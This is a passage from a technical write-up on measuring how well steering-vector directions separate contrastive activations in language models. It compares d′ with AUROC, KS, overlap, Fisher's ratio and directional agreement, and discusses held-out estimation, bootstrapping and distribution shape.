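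The two activations in a contrastive pair are not independent because they come from the same question, so chance differences between questions partly cancel. If the two activations have a correlation of r in every dimension, the factor 2 in the formula becomes 2(1 − r). With r = 0.8, the inflation in the example without a true effect falls from 0.89 to 0.40.

Unbalanced answer letters have the opposite effect. If 130 of 250 positive answers are B and 120 are A, 4% of the difference between the letters remains in the steering vector.

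PR also varies between models and layers. Li and Subramani counted how many directions they needed to account for most of the variance in a layer. The number fell gradually in Llama and Gemma models, but collapsed in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia and rose again near the end. Comparisons of in-sample d′ across layers may therefore favour layers with more effective dimensions. Limited samples also bias estimates of PR downward, so with 500 activations, a true PR of 100 comes out at roughly 83.

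The published steering studies compute d′ in-sample. Braun uses the activations that define the steering vector, and so does *Sweep Less, Steer More*, with 300 examples for multiple-choice questions and 128 pairs for free text. Inflation probably affects the rankings of behaviours less than the d′ values, because it raises every d′ without changing their order if n and PR are similar for all behaviours. Inflation also matters little when d′ is very high. With 128 examples per set and as many as 4,000 effective dimensions, an in-sample d′ of 30 would still be about 28.9 after correction. Both studies tested steering on separate questions, so circular analysis does not inflate their steering results.

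*Sweep Less, Steer More* provides some evidence on whether separation in the training data carries over to new data. For myopic reward in Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT, the two groups of training activations were far apart at layer 21, and the activations of answers to new questions fell on the matching sides of the midpoint. For survival instinct, which had a low d′, the activations overlapped heavily. This fits the derivation, in which high d′ values carry over to new data better than low ones. The comparison does not measure inflation, because the paper gives no d′ for the new activations.

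### Held-out estimates

The simplest remedy is to find the direction with one part of the data and measure d′ on the rest. Both activations in a pair have to go into the same part. Otherwise, the question they share could affect the direction through one activation and so influence the result for the other.

The researcher should keep the sign of d′. If there is no true effect, the held-out value is as likely to be negative as positive, and it averages zero over many splits. With absolute values, the average would be above zero again.

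A single split wastes data, which matters when there are only a hundred pairs. Cross-validation avoids this by dividing the pairs into, say, five groups and holding out each group in turn:

```
function held_out_d_prime(pos, neg):
    divide the pairs at random into 5 groups
    for each group g:
        s = mean of pos outside g - mean of neg outside g
        p = (pos in g) @ s
        q = (neg in g) @ s
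        spread = sqrt((sample_var(p) + sample_var(q)) / 2)
        d[g] = (mean(p) - mean(q)) / spread
    return average of d
```

The function computes d′ separately in each group because the five directions differ slightly, and pooling the projections would add those differences to the spread. With 250 pairs, each direction is computed from 200 pairs and each d′ from the remaining 50. This requires no further runs of the model. To use LDA or logistic regression, the researcher replaces the line of code that computes `s` with the fitting procedure.

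Any choice that depends on the labels must be made without using the held-out pairs. For example, a researcher who computes d′ on the held-out pairs at 22 layers and reports the highest value has used those pairs to choose the layer. This inflates the result even if the direction at each layer was fitted on other pairs. The researcher needs a third set of pairs to measure d′ at the chosen layer.

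### Label swaps and the bootstrap

Randomly swapping labels within pairs shows how large in-sample d′ would be without a true effect. For each pair, the researcher swaps the positive and negative activations with probability one half. They then compute a new steering vector and its in-sample d′, and repeat the procedure perhaps 1,000 times. If only 3 of the 1,000 values are at least as large as the original d′, chance is unlikely to explain the original result.

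Swapping labels within pairs keeps each question in both sets, so the result has the right constant for paired data. Shuffling all the labels freely would lose this advantage. With multiple-choice questions, the researcher should also swap as many pairs whose positive answer is A as pairs whose positive answer is B, so that the letters stay balanced. If the direction is fitted, the researcher has to repeat the entire fit after each round of swaps. If the refitted direction also separates the swapped labels perfectly, the original separation was uninformative.

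Inflation adds to the square of d′, so the swaps can also be used to roughly correct for it, by subtracting the square of the typical swapped value from the square of the in-sample d′ and taking the square root. For example, an in-sample d′ of 1.34 and a typical swapped value of 0.89 give a corrected d′ of √(1.80 − 0.80) = 1. The correction is less accurate when the real effect is strong, because the swaps add the difference between the means to the spread.

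The bootstrap instead estimates how much d′ would vary with a different sample of questions. The researcher draws 250 pairs at random with replacement from the original 250, so some appear several times and others not at all, and then computes d′. They repeat both steps many times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the values. Drawing whole pairs preserves the correlation between the two activations in each pair.

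Applying the bootstrap to in-sample d′ makes the inflation worse, because each new steering vector contains chance differences from both the original sample and the redrawing. In the example with a PR of 100 and no true effect, the bootstrap values would centre on about 1.26, above the already inflated 0.89. It is better to fix the direction using one part of the data and redraw only the held-out pairs. To include uncertainty about the direction, the researcher can compute the direction from the redrawn pairs and measure d′ on the pairs that were not drawn, about 37% of the total. Splitting the data after redrawing would be a mistake, because copies of the same pair could end up in both parts.

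### The standard error for a fixed direction

Even an uninflated d′ is only an estimate. If the direction is fixed in advance and the projections are normal, independent and equally spread in both sets, the standard error is approximately

SE ≈ √(2/n + d′² / (4n))

The first term comes from estimating the two means. When activations are measured in standard deviations, each sample mean has a variance of 1/n, so their difference has a variance of 2/n. The second term comes from estimating the standard deviation. With 2n values, this estimate has a relative error of about 1/√(4n), which adds an error of about d′/√(4n) to d′.

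| d′ | SE, n = 50 | SE, n = 250 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.33 |

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors to each side of the estimate. For a d′ of 3, it runs from about 2.4 to 3.6 with n = 50 and from about 2.7 to 3.3 with n = 250, where n is the number of held-out activations in each set. Activations used to determine the direction do not count towards n.

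The difference between two behaviours' d′ estimates includes the sampling error of both. If each behaviour has 50 held-out activations per set and a d′ near 3, the difference has a standard error of about 0.41, so values of 2.8 and 3.3 do not show that one behaviour is better separated than the other. When the two activations of a pair are positively correlated along the line, the first term of the formula is too large, and a bootstrap over held-out pairs gives a more accurate interval. The bootstrap is also safer than the formula when the distributions are far from normal.

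## Reading d′ beside other separability metrics

Many papers report AUROC, accuracy or an overlap coefficient instead of d′. If both sets of projections are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, a reader can convert d′ into any of these metrics with a short formula. The formulas are approximate for real activations, and a large gap between a converted value and a measured one suggests that the distributions don't fit these assumptions.

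### Cohen's d and Fisher's ratio

Cohen's d is a common measure of effect size in psychology. It divides the difference between two group means by a pooled standard deviation:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / √(((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2))

If the groups are the same size, as they are with contrastive pairs, the pooled variance is the average of the two variances. Cohen's d then equals d′ computed with sample variance, apart from the sign.

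When groups differ in size, Cohen's d gives more weight to the larger group's variance, whereas d′ weights both variances equally. Suppose 400 positive projections have a standard deviation of 1, 100 negative projections have a standard deviation of 3, and the means are 4 apart. Cohen's d is then 4/1.61 = 2.49, and d′ is 4/2.24 = 1.79. Filtering out unsuitable responses can leave groups this unequal in size.

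Cohen's benchmarks for effect size (0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large) are of little use for activations. At a d′ of 0.8, two normal distributions still share 69% of their area, so an effect that Cohen calls large would be poor separation for a steering vector.

Fisher's ratio is the quantity that LDA maximises. On a single line, its usual form is

J = (mean(P⁺) − mean(P⁻))² / (var P⁺ + var P⁻)

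Fisher's ratio J divides the squared difference between two groups' means by the sum of their variances. The square of d′ has the same numerator but divides by half that sum, so J = d′²/2. J and the absolute value of d′ therefore always produce the same ranking, although squaring exaggerates the gaps, so d′ values of 5 and 10 become ratios of 12.5 and 50. Fisher's ratio doesn't show which group has the higher mean, but it extends to more than two groups, such as numbers grouped by their last digit.

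Papers define the Fisher ratio in several ways. The version in the comparison of the transformer and the LSTM equals d′²/4 for two equal groups. According to *TopoSteer* (2026), LayerNavigator, a method for choosing layers, uses a variant that divides the scatter between the groups by the total scatter. In one dimension, with equal groups, this variant equals d′²/(d′² + 4), so it cannot exceed 1. It is 0.20 at a d′ of 1, 0.86 at 5 and 0.96 at 10. Fisher ratios from two papers are therefore not directly comparable if their denominators differ.

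### Metrics based on thresholds and order

The remaining metrics are easier to understand with a small example. Suppose the projections are:

- negative: 0, 1, 2, 3, 4
- positive: 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 5.5, 6.5

The means are 2 and 4.5, and the sample variance is 2.5 in both sets, so d′ is 2.5/1.58 = 1.58.

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a random positive example has a higher projection than a random negative one. Here the positive projection is higher in 22 of the 25 positive-negative pairs, so AUROC is 0.88. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and a value below 0.5 means the negative examples tend to have higher projections.

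AUROC depends only on the order of the projections, so a single extreme activation has limited influence on it. If the highest positive projection were 26.5 instead of 6.5, AUROC would still be 0.88, but d′ would fall to 0.90. The outlier would move the means further apart, but it would increase the spread by a larger factor.

Best-threshold accuracy is the share of activations on the correct side of the best possible threshold. No threshold does better here than 3.25, which has four of the five positive projections above it and four of the five negative ones below it, for an accuracy of 80%.

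The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest vertical distance between the two cumulative distributions. This is also the largest difference between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate across all thresholds, which medical researchers call Youden's index. In the example it is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Das and Geisler show that the threshold with the largest difference corresponds to the point on the receiver operating characteristic farthest from the diagonal.

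When the groups are the same size and the positive group has the higher projections, best-threshold accuracy is (1 + KS)/2, so an accuracy of 80% and a KS statistic of 0.6 are the same result on two scales. Both slightly overstate the separation when the researcher chooses the threshold on the same data. With 250 activations in each set and no difference between the distributions, KS would still average about 0.08, and best-threshold accuracy would be about 54%.

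Unlike d′, the KS statistic also responds to differences in spread and shape. For two normal distributions with the same mean and standard deviations of 1 and 3, d′ is 0 and AUROC is 0.5, but KS is 0.24.

The overlap coefficient is the area that lies under both density curves. It is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no values in common. *Measuring Distribution Similarities Between Samples* defines it equivalently as 1 minus half the total area between the curves.

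A sample contains only individual values, so the researcher first has to estimate the curves. Das and Geisler warn that an overlap calculated from histograms depends on the choice of bins. In the example, the overlap is 0.6 with bins of width 1 starting at 0, but falls to 0 with bins of width 0.5, because no bin then contains projections from both sets. *Not normal*, a simulation study of effect sizes for skewed psychological data, describes a version that uses smooth curves, for which the researcher has to choose how strongly to smooth.

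The detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate is a more practical metric for a developer who wants to use projections to flag conversations in which a model shows some behaviour. The developer sets a threshold that only 1% of negative examples exceed, then measures the share of positive examples that exceed it. At this false-alarm rate, 10,000 ordinary conversations would lead to 100 unnecessary reviews.

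Five negative projections are too few to find this threshold. The example only shows that a threshold just above 4 catches 60% of the positive projections with no false alarms. Even with 250 negative examples, only two or three would lie above the 1% threshold, so its position would be very uncertain.

AUROC, best-threshold accuracy, KS and the detection rate stay the same when the scale is stretched or compressed without changing the order of the values. *Measuring Distribution Similarities Between Samples* reports the same property for the overlap coefficient under smooth transformations. d′, however, can change. If the negative projections are 0, 1 and 2 and the positive ones are 3, 4 and 5, d′ is 3 and AUROC is 1. Squaring every projection lowers d′ to 2.56 and leaves AUROC at 1. For the same reason, a classifier's raw scores and the probabilities calculated from them have the same AUROC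 but usually different d′ values.

### Converting d′ into the other metrics

We derive the conversions on a scale where the negative mean is 0, the positive mean is d′ and both standard deviations are 1. The function Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the inverse of z.

- **Accuracy:** the best threshold is halfway between the means, at d′/2. The share of each distribution on the correct side is Φ(d′/2).
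- **AUROC:** subtract a random negative projection from a random positive one. The result has a mean of d′ and a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. The probability that it is above zero is Φ(d′/√2).
- **KS:** at the halfway threshold, the hit rate is Φ(d′/2) and the false-alarm rate is 1 − Φ(d′/2). Their difference is 2Φ(d′/2) − 1.
- **Overlap:** the shared area consists of two equal tails, one on each side of the halfway point. Together they have an area of 2Φ(−d′/2), which is also 1 − KS.
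- **Detection rate at 1% false alarms:** the threshold has to be 2.33 standard deviations above the negative mean, so the rate is Φ(d′ − 2.33).

*Not normal* gives the same overlap formula with the absolute value of Cohen's d in place of d′. Das and Geisler's overlap is half as large for two equally likely groups, because they multiply each curve by its group's probability. Their overlap equals the error rate at the best threshold.

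| d′ | Fisher's ratio | Accuracy | AUROC | KS | Overlap | Detection at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 59.9% | 0.638 | 0.197 | 0.803 | 3.4% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 69.1% | 0.760 | 0.383 | 0.617 | 9.2% |
| 2 | 2 | 84.1% | 0.921 | 0.683 | 0.317 | 37% |
| 3 | 4.5 | 93.3% | 0.983 | 0.866 | 0.134 | 75% |
| 5 | 12.5 | 99.4% | 0.9998 | 0.988 | 0.012 | 99.6% |
| 10 | 50 | 99.99997% | 1 − 8 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.9999994 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | almost 100% |

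These formulas fit the ten projections in the example quite well. A d′ of 1.58 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.87, an accuracy of 79% and a KS statistic of 0.57, close to the measured 0.88, 80% and 0.6. The overlap calculated from d′ is 0.43, which is between the two histogram estimates.

The conversions can also be reversed to get d′ from accuracy, as 2z(accuracy), or from AUROC, as √2 · z(AUROC). For example, an AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a d′ of 2.33. At that d′, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate detects only half of the positive examples, so a monitor can be rather poor even when its AUROC looks excellent.

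As Das and Geisler note, the conversion from AUROC gives the version of d′ that uses the root mean square of the standard deviations, which is the version interpretability researchers compute. It therefore also works for normal distributions with different standard deviations. The conversion from Fisher's ratio is exact for any data, but the remaining conversions can be far off when the standard deviations differ.

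### Differences above a d′ of 5

The main advantage of d′ is that it can still rank cases in which the two sets are already well separated. In the table, AUROC rises by only 0.0002 as d′ goes from 5 to 10.

In a finite sample, AUROC and KS are exactly 1 once every positive projection is higher than every negative one, however wide the gap is. Braun prefers d′ to metrics that only reflect overlap because d′ also captures the margin between distributions that no longer overlap. *Sweep Less, Steer More* uses d′ to rank 22 layers of a model. If several layers separated the training activations completely, AUROC would give them all the same score.

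For ordinary classification, differences between d′ values from 5 to 10 hardly matter. With 250 activations in each set, a threshold halfway between the means would misclassify about three of the 500 activations at a d′ of 5, and on average fewer than one at 6. At 7 or 10, a researcher would most likely see no errors. If the activations are normally distributed, the error rates are about 2 in 10,000 at 7 and 3 in 10 million at 10, but a sample of 500 is too small to show whether the activations follow the normal curve that far into its tails.

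Das and Geisler describe a similar problem in testing whether a normal distribution fits data well. If the classes are well separated, the best boundary gives near-perfect accuracy for both the real data and the fitted distribution, so comparing the two accuracies doesn't show how good the fit is. They therefore move the boundary into regions where errors occur and compare the error rates there.

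An exception is a monitor that must raise very few false alarms. A monitor that allows only one false alarm per million negative examples needs a threshold 4.75 standard deviations above the negative mean. It would detect about 60% of positive examples at a d′ of 5 and nearly all at 10. The developer would still need millions of negative examples to confirm the false-alarm rate.

The margin could matter more for steering, since d′ is the size of one steering step in units of the existing spread of activations. At a d′ of 10, the spread within each set is half as large relative to this step as it is at a d′ of 5. No separability metric can show whether the model's answers also change more reliably, so that has to be tested by experiment.

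### Braun's check against three other metrics

To validate d′, Braun compared it with AUROC, the KS statistic and the overlap coefficient across his 36 behaviours and found that it correlated significantly with each. He describes the correlations as strong and concludes that d′ captures the same notion of separability.

That is a reasonable conclusion, but statistical significance is weak evidence of agreement here. For normal distributions with equal spread, all four metrics would rank the behaviours identically, with the order reversed for overlap, so their rank correlations should be close to 1 or −1. With a correlation just above the significance threshold of about 0.33, the metrics could still rank many behaviours differently. The three comparisons are also less independent than they seem, because the overlap coefficient is exactly 1 − KS if the two density curves cross only once.

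The check also cannot show that d′ predicts steering better than AUROC does. Braun correlated d′ with steering success but did not report the same test for the other three metrics. His argument about the margin applies mainly to the most steerable behaviours, whose positive and negative activations are fully separated. A direct test would use only those behaviours, which AUROC cannot rank, and measure whether the ones with a higher d′ are easier to steer.

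### Directional agreement

All the metrics so far treat the positive and negative activations as two separate sets. Directional agreement uses the pairs. For each contrastive pair, the researcher subtracts the negative activation from the positive one and computes the cosine similarity between this difference and the steering vector:

cosine = (a⁺ − a⁻) · s / (‖a⁺ − a⁻‖ ‖s‖)

The average over all pairs gives one value for the dataset. Braun also compares the differences with each other, which shows whether they point in a similar direction.

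Braun points out that the mean cosine similarity, unlike the steering vector, depends on the pairing. The table shows this for the six activations from the worked example of d′, where the steering vector is (3, 0).

| Pairing | Differences | Mean cosine | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) with (0, 1); (4, 0) with (2, 0); (5, 2) with (1, 2) | (3, 0), (2, 0), (4, 0) | 1 | 3 |
| (3, 1) with (2, 0); (4, 0) with (1, 2); (5, 2) with (0, 1) | (1, 1), (3, −2), (5, 1) | 0.84 | 3 |

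When both activations in a pair come from the same question, subtracting one from the other removes whatever the question contributes equally to both. Directional agreement therefore excludes variation between questions in this shared contribution, while d′ includes it. But directional agreement includes differences perpendicular to the steering vector, which projection removes before d′ is computed.

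In the first case, every pair differs by the same vector δ, but the activations vary along δ from question to question, with a standard deviation of 5‖δ‖. For example, some questions about money might push the activation far towards impatience whichever answer follows. The steering vector is δ, so the cosine is 1 for every pair. But the two means are only ‖δ‖ apart, so d′ is 1/5 = 0.2, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.56. You could hardly tell from a single activation which answer it came from, but you could always tell if you saw both activations in a pair, because the positive one is further along δ.

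In the second case, the standard deviation along δ is only 0.2‖δ‖, so d′ is 1/0.2 = 5 and the two sets barely overlap. But each pair's difference also contains random noise of length 3‖δ‖ at right angles to δ. A typical difference is √(1² + 3²) = √10 times as long as δ, so its cosine similarity with δ is 1/√10, or about 0.32. Two differences from separate pairs have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, because their noise is unrelated.

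Such noise is easy to overlook in a space with thousands of dimensions. If it is spread evenly over 1,000 dimensions, it amounts to less than 0.1‖δ‖ in each. Averaging 250 differences to get the steering vector reduces the noise to length 3‖δ‖/√250 = 0.19‖δ‖, so the steering vector still has a cosine of 0.98 with δ. The differences from individual pairs can therefore be poorly aligned with an accurate steering vector.

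Braun's results suggest that a cosine of 0.32 is not unusual. He divided the length of each pair's difference by the length of the steering vector. The ratios centred near 2 for the most steerable behaviours, and their mean was above 4 for the least steerable ones. The average projection of the differences onto the steering vector's direction equals the steering vector's length, and the lengths of the differences vary little within a behaviour. Typical cosines are therefore roughly the reciprocals of these ratios, about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and below 0.25 for the least. The second case's ratio, √10 ≈ 3.2, lies between those of the two groups.

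Braun and colleagues found that directional agreement and d′ correlate across the 36 behaviours, so real data rarely resemble either extreme. A simple model explains why. Suppose the activations vary equally in k uncorrelated dimensions, and the two activations in a pair have a correlation of r in each dimension. Then

cosine ≈ 1 / √(1 + 2(1 − r)k / d′²)

With k = 100 and r = 0.8, the cosine is about 0.30 at a d′ of 2, 0.62 at 5 and 0.85 at 10. If k and r are similar for all behaviours, cosine and d′ rank the behaviours in the same order.

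Disagreement between the metrics can help a researcher diagnose a dataset. A high cosine with a low d′ suggests that the questions vary strongly along the steering direction. More uniform questions would raise d′ without changing what the model represents. A low cosine with a high d′ suggests that the pairs also differ in many ways unrelated to the steering direction, such as topic-specific details of the two answers.

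### Which metric answers which question

| Question | Metric | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| How large is one steering step compared with the spread along the line? | d′ | Depends only on means and variances |
| Which of several well-separated cases has the widest margin? | d′ or Fisher's ratio | The margin may not affect the model's answers |
| How well separated are more than two groups? | Fisher's ratio | Papers scale it differently |
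| How large is the difference by the standards of psychology? | Cohen's d | The usual benchmarks are too low for activations |
| How often does a positive example score higher than a negative one? | AUROC | Stays at 1 once the sets no longer overlap |
| How many activations can one threshold classify correctly? | Best-threshold accuracy | Optimistic unless measured on new data |
| Do the distributions differ in any way, including spread and shape? | KS statistic | Does not show what kind of difference it is |
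| How much of the two distributions coincides? | Overlap coefficient | Depends on bins or smoothing |
| How many positive examples will a monitor catch with few false alarms? | Detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate | Requires many negative examples |
| Do individual pairs differ in the same direction? | Directional agreement | Does not show whether the two sets overlap |

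## When the distributions are skewed, clustered, unequal in spread or heavily overlapping

d′ depends only on the mean and variance of each set of projections, so datasets that share these four numbers have the same d′ even if their distributions have very different shapes. In the table, the means are −1 and +1 and both standard deviations are 1, so d′ is always 2.

| Positive projections (the negative ones are their mirror image) | AUROC | Best-threshold accuracy |
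|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 0.921 | 84% |
| Half at 0, half at 2 | 0.875 | 75% |
| 80% at 0.5, 20% at 3 | 1 | 100% |

Two pairs of distributions can have the same d′ but overlap by different amounts. In both examples here, the negative projections mirror the positive ones around 0, the means are 1 and −1, and each set has a standard deviation of 1, so d′ is 2. If half the positive projections are at 0 and half are at 2, then half of each set is at 0. If 80% are at 0.5 and 20% are at 3, every positive projection is above 0 and every negative one is below it, so the sets don't overlap.

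High values of d′ are safer to interpret than low ones. By Cantelli's inequality, at most 1/(1 + k²) of any distribution lies k or more standard deviations below its mean. If the standard deviations are equal, a threshold halfway between the means is d′/2 standard deviations from each, so at least d′²/(d′² + 4) of each set is on the correct side, whatever its shape. This minimum is 50% at a d′ of 2, 86% at 5 and 96% at 10. If the standard deviations differ, a threshold closer to the narrower set guarantees at least the same percentages. A d′ of 10 therefore rules out heavy overlap among the activations measured, but a d′ of 1 or 2 is compatible with anything from heavy overlap to none.

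### Unequal spread

When two normal distributions have different standard deviations, σ₁ and σ₂, there is more than one way to express the distance between their means in standard deviations. Das and Geisler compare three indices:

d′ₐ = |μ₁ − μ₂| / √(½(σ₁² + σ₂²))

d′ₑ = |μ₁ − μ₂| / (½(σ₁ + σ₂))

d′_b = 2z(accuracy of the best possible classifier)

Interpretability researchers compute d′ₐ, which divides the difference between the means by the root mean square of the two standard deviations. d′ₑ divides it by their ordinary average. d′_b is based on the error rate of the best possible classifier when the two sets are equally common. It is the distance between the means of two normal distributions, each with a standard deviation of 1, that would give the same error rate. If the distributions are normal and σ₁ = σ₂, all three are the same.

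Suppose the negative projections have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the positive ones have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5. The narrow negative curve is higher between −1.88 and 1.80, and the wide positive curve is higher everywhere else. The best classifier therefore uses two thresholds and labels a projection negative only if it falls between them. It correctly classifies 93.4% of the negative projections and 71.8% of the positive ones, or 82.6% overall.

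| Index | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| d′ₐ | 1/√13 | 0.28 |
| d′ₑ | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| d′_b | 2z(0.826) | 1.88 |

The conversion from d′ to AUROC still works. A random positive projection minus a random negative one has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1 + 25 = 26, so AUROC is Φ(1/√26) = 0.578, which is exactly Φ(d′ₐ/√2). The conversion to accuracy fails because Φ(d′ₐ/2) gives 55.5%, while a single threshold at 1.80 classifies 70% correctly and the pair of thresholds classifies 83% correctly.

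According to Das and Geisler, Simpson and Fitter argued for d′ₐ because it gives the accuracy of an observer who sees one example of each kind and picks the larger as the signal. This accuracy is the AUROC. Das and Geisler object that picking the larger is not the best rule when the spreads differ. In the example, a projection of −8 almost certainly comes from the wide positive distribution, but an observer using this rule would nearly always call it negative.

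For normal distributions in one dimension, d′ₐ is never larger than d′ₑ, and d′ₑ is never larger than d′_b. When the means are far apart, the difference between d′ₑ and d′_b disappears, but d′ₐ is still too low. It is 5% too low if one standard deviation is twice the other, 17% if it is five times the other, and approaches 29% as that ratio grows without bound. Moderately unequal spread therefore has little effect on a ranking of well-separated behaviours, but it matters much more when the means are close.

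Whether the d′ₐ of 0.28 is misleading depends on how the researcher will use it. A steering vector moves every activation by the same amount, so it leaves the spread unchanged. In the example, steering would move the negative projections from around 0 to around 1, where they would still form a narrow peak in the middle of the wide positive distribution. This shift is small compared with the spread of the positive set, which is why d′ₐ is low. For a monitor that can use two thresholds, d′_b is the better guide. It may also be relevant to steering methods that change the spread. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) describes one, Representation Surgery, which transforms activations to match both the mean and the covariance of a concept's distribution.

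### Skew and outliers

A skewed distribution has a longer tail on one side. An exponential distribution, for example, starts abruptly at its highest point and then tails off. If the positive and negative sets both follow an exponential distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the positive set is shifted 2 units higher, d′ is 2.

| Shape of both sets | AUROC | Best-threshold accuracy | Detection at 1% false alarms |
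|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.921 | 84% | 37% |
| Long tail towards higher values | 0.932 | 93% | 7% |
| Long tail towards lower values | 0.932 | 93% | 87% |

The direction of the tail strongly affects the detection rate but barely changes AUROC. When the tail points towards higher values, a few negative projections reach far into the positive range. The developer has to set the threshold above nearly all the negative projections, so the monitor catches only 7% of cases. When the tail points towards lower values, the negative projections end abruptly and most positive ones lie beyond them, so the monitor catches 87%. Neither d′ nor AUROC distinguishes these two monitors.

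Outliers can reduce d′ without reducing the separation. Let the two sets have means of −1 and +1 and standard deviations of 0.2, so that d′ is 10. Now move 2% of the positive projections, five out of 250, from around +1 to around +21. The positive mean rises to 1.4, and the positive variance increases from 0.04 to 0.04 + 0.02 · 0.98 · 20² = 7.88. Therefore

d′ = 2.4 / √(½(7.88 + 0.04)) = 1.2

The two sets are still perfectly separated, and the outliers are further from the negative set than before. If both distributions were normal, a d′ of 1.2 would correspond to an AUROC of 0.80, but the actual AUROC is 1. Moving the same five projections further out lowers d′ towards a limit of 0.2.

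Activations that are unusual in some other direction can also distort d′, because they tilt the difference-of-means line. Suppose the same five activations instead move 20 units at right angles to the original line. The positive mean shifts by 0.4 in that direction, so the new line tilts by 11 degrees and the outliers lie 3.9 units further along it than the other positive activations. If the remaining spread is 0.2 in both directions, d′ falls from 10 to 4.7. A programming error that records the wrong token for a few inputs could have this effect. The steering vector would then be slightly wrong too, so the researcher should correct or remove those inputs and recompute both the vector and d′, rather than only leave the outliers out of d′.

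### Clusters within a set

Suppose half the positive projections are in the same place as the negative ones, around −1, and the other half are around +3. Every cluster has a standard deviation of 0.2. The positive mean is 1, and the positive variance is 0.04 + 2² = 4.04, so

d′ = 2 / √(½(4.04 + 0.04)) = 1.4

Half the positive projections are no higher, on average, than the negative ones, and the other half are higher than every negative one. AUROC is therefore ½ · 0.5 + ½ · 1 = 0.75, whereas the normal conversion from d′ gives 0.84. The conversion overestimates AUROC but underestimates a monitor's detection rate. At a threshold with 1% false alarms, it gives a detection rate of 18%, but the monitor would detect about 50% of positive examples.

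Adding the steering vector once moves a typical negative activation from −1 to +1, the mean of the positive activations. This mean lies in the middle of the gap between the two positive clusters, about ten standard deviations from the nearest positive examples, a problem that d′ doesn't reveal. Doubling the vector's strength would move the negative activations to the upper cluster.

Such clusters may arise if a dataset covers several topics. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) models activations as many local regions, each a normal distribution with its own centre and covariance. Steering towards a region's centre consistently promoted the region's broad topic, while steering along the directions in which its activations vary often promoted a narrower concept within that topic. These examples, which the paper presents as qualitative evidence, make clusters plausible in a positive set with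 varied topics, but don't show how common clusters are on a difference-of-means line.

Answer letters are another possible source of clusters. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* plotted activations from multiple-choice questions using principal component analysis (PCA), which projects data onto the directions of greatest variance. Activations for A and B always formed separate clusters in these plots. The two-dimensional plots don't show whether these activations also differ along the difference-of-means line. If the difference between letters is perpendicular to that line, projecting the activations onto the line removes it.

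Even if A and B answers are equally common in the positive and negative sets, the answer letter can still lower d′ when it shifts activations along the line onto which they are projected. For example, suppose the class means are ±1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the letter A adds 0.8 to every projection while B subtracts 0.8. The positive clusters are then at 1.8 and 0.2, and the negative ones at −0.2 and −1.8. The variance of each set rises from 0.09 to 0.73, and d′ drops from 6.7 to 2.3. A researcher can test for this by keeping the same line and comparing positive and negative answers separately for each letter. In the example, d′ is 6.7 within each letter.

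Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found indirect evidence that answer letters matter. Even when the labels were balanced ("Yes" and "No" as well as A and B), models were easier to steer when the positive answer had a particular label. The preferred label differed between datasets. It was B in one dataset about corrigibility and A in one about self-awareness. In datasets that responded poorly to steering, the effects on individual questions often formed two clusters, sometimes with one on the wrong side of zero. Because these are clusters of steering effects rather than projected activations, the link to d′ is only a hypothesis.

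### Separation without a difference in means

d′ can be 0 even if the two sets hardly overlap. Suppose the negative projections have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while half the positive ones are around −5 and half around +5, also with a standard deviation of 1. Both means are 0, so d′ is 0 and AUROC is 0.5. But a classifier that answers "negative" between −2.64 and 2.64 is right 99.1% of the time. The overlap coefficient is 0.017, and d′_b is 4.8.

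A behaviour such as "expresses strong political opinions" might produce this pattern. On a line from political left to right, neutral texts would be in the middle and opinionated ones at both ends. No single vector could move a neutral activation towards both ends at once, so a low d′ would be a reasonable warning about steering. But it wouldn't mean that the model fails to distinguish strong opinions from neutral text.

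In a real sample, the two means would differ slightly by chance, and the difference-of-means line would point in the direction of that difference. The line might be perpendicular to the left–right direction, in which case even a histogram of the projections would not show the two clusters. The researcher would have to look for them in the full activations.

### The shapes in Braun's data

Braun plotted the projections of 500 positive and 500 negative activations for each behaviour and describes the two distributions as similar in shape. The projections cluster tightly around the two means for behaviours that were easy to steer, but overlap and vary widely for less steerable ones. Because the shapes are similar, very unequal spread is a less likely explanation for the low d′ values in his data. Both distributions could still be skewed in the same way or contain clusters, which answer letters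 could cause.

Braun reports that, for each behaviour, the distribution of lengths of the differences within pairs has a single peak and is roughly symmetric, with a slightly longer tail towards high values. He concludes that complex distributions with several peaks are not the reason some behaviours are hard to steer.

That conclusion holds for the lengths but not necessarily for projected activations, because a length contains no information about direction. In the example where half the positive projections are at −1 and half at +3, half the pairs differ by 0 along the line and half by 4. If every pair also differs by 8 units at right angles to the line, the lengths of the differences are 8 and √(64 + 16) = 8.9. If the lengths have a standard deviation of 0.5 around each of these values, their two peaks merge into one, although the clusters on the line are twenty of their own standard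 deviations apart. The example is realistic in one respect, since the average length is about 4.2 times that of the steering vector and Braun reports averages above 4 for his least steerable behaviours.

### Checking the shape

A histogram of both sets on the same axis is the quickest check and reveals most of the problems described here. A quantile plot, which needs no bins, shows each sorted set against the quantiles of a standard normal distribution. Normally distributed projections form a straight line whose slope is their standard deviation. If two such sets have equal spread, their lines are parallel, and d′ is the vertical distance between them divided by the slope. Skew bends a line, clusters produce a step, and outliers appear as isolated points far off the end.

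Reporting AUROC alongside d′ provides a numerical check, because the researcher can compare it with the value that the normal conversion predicts.

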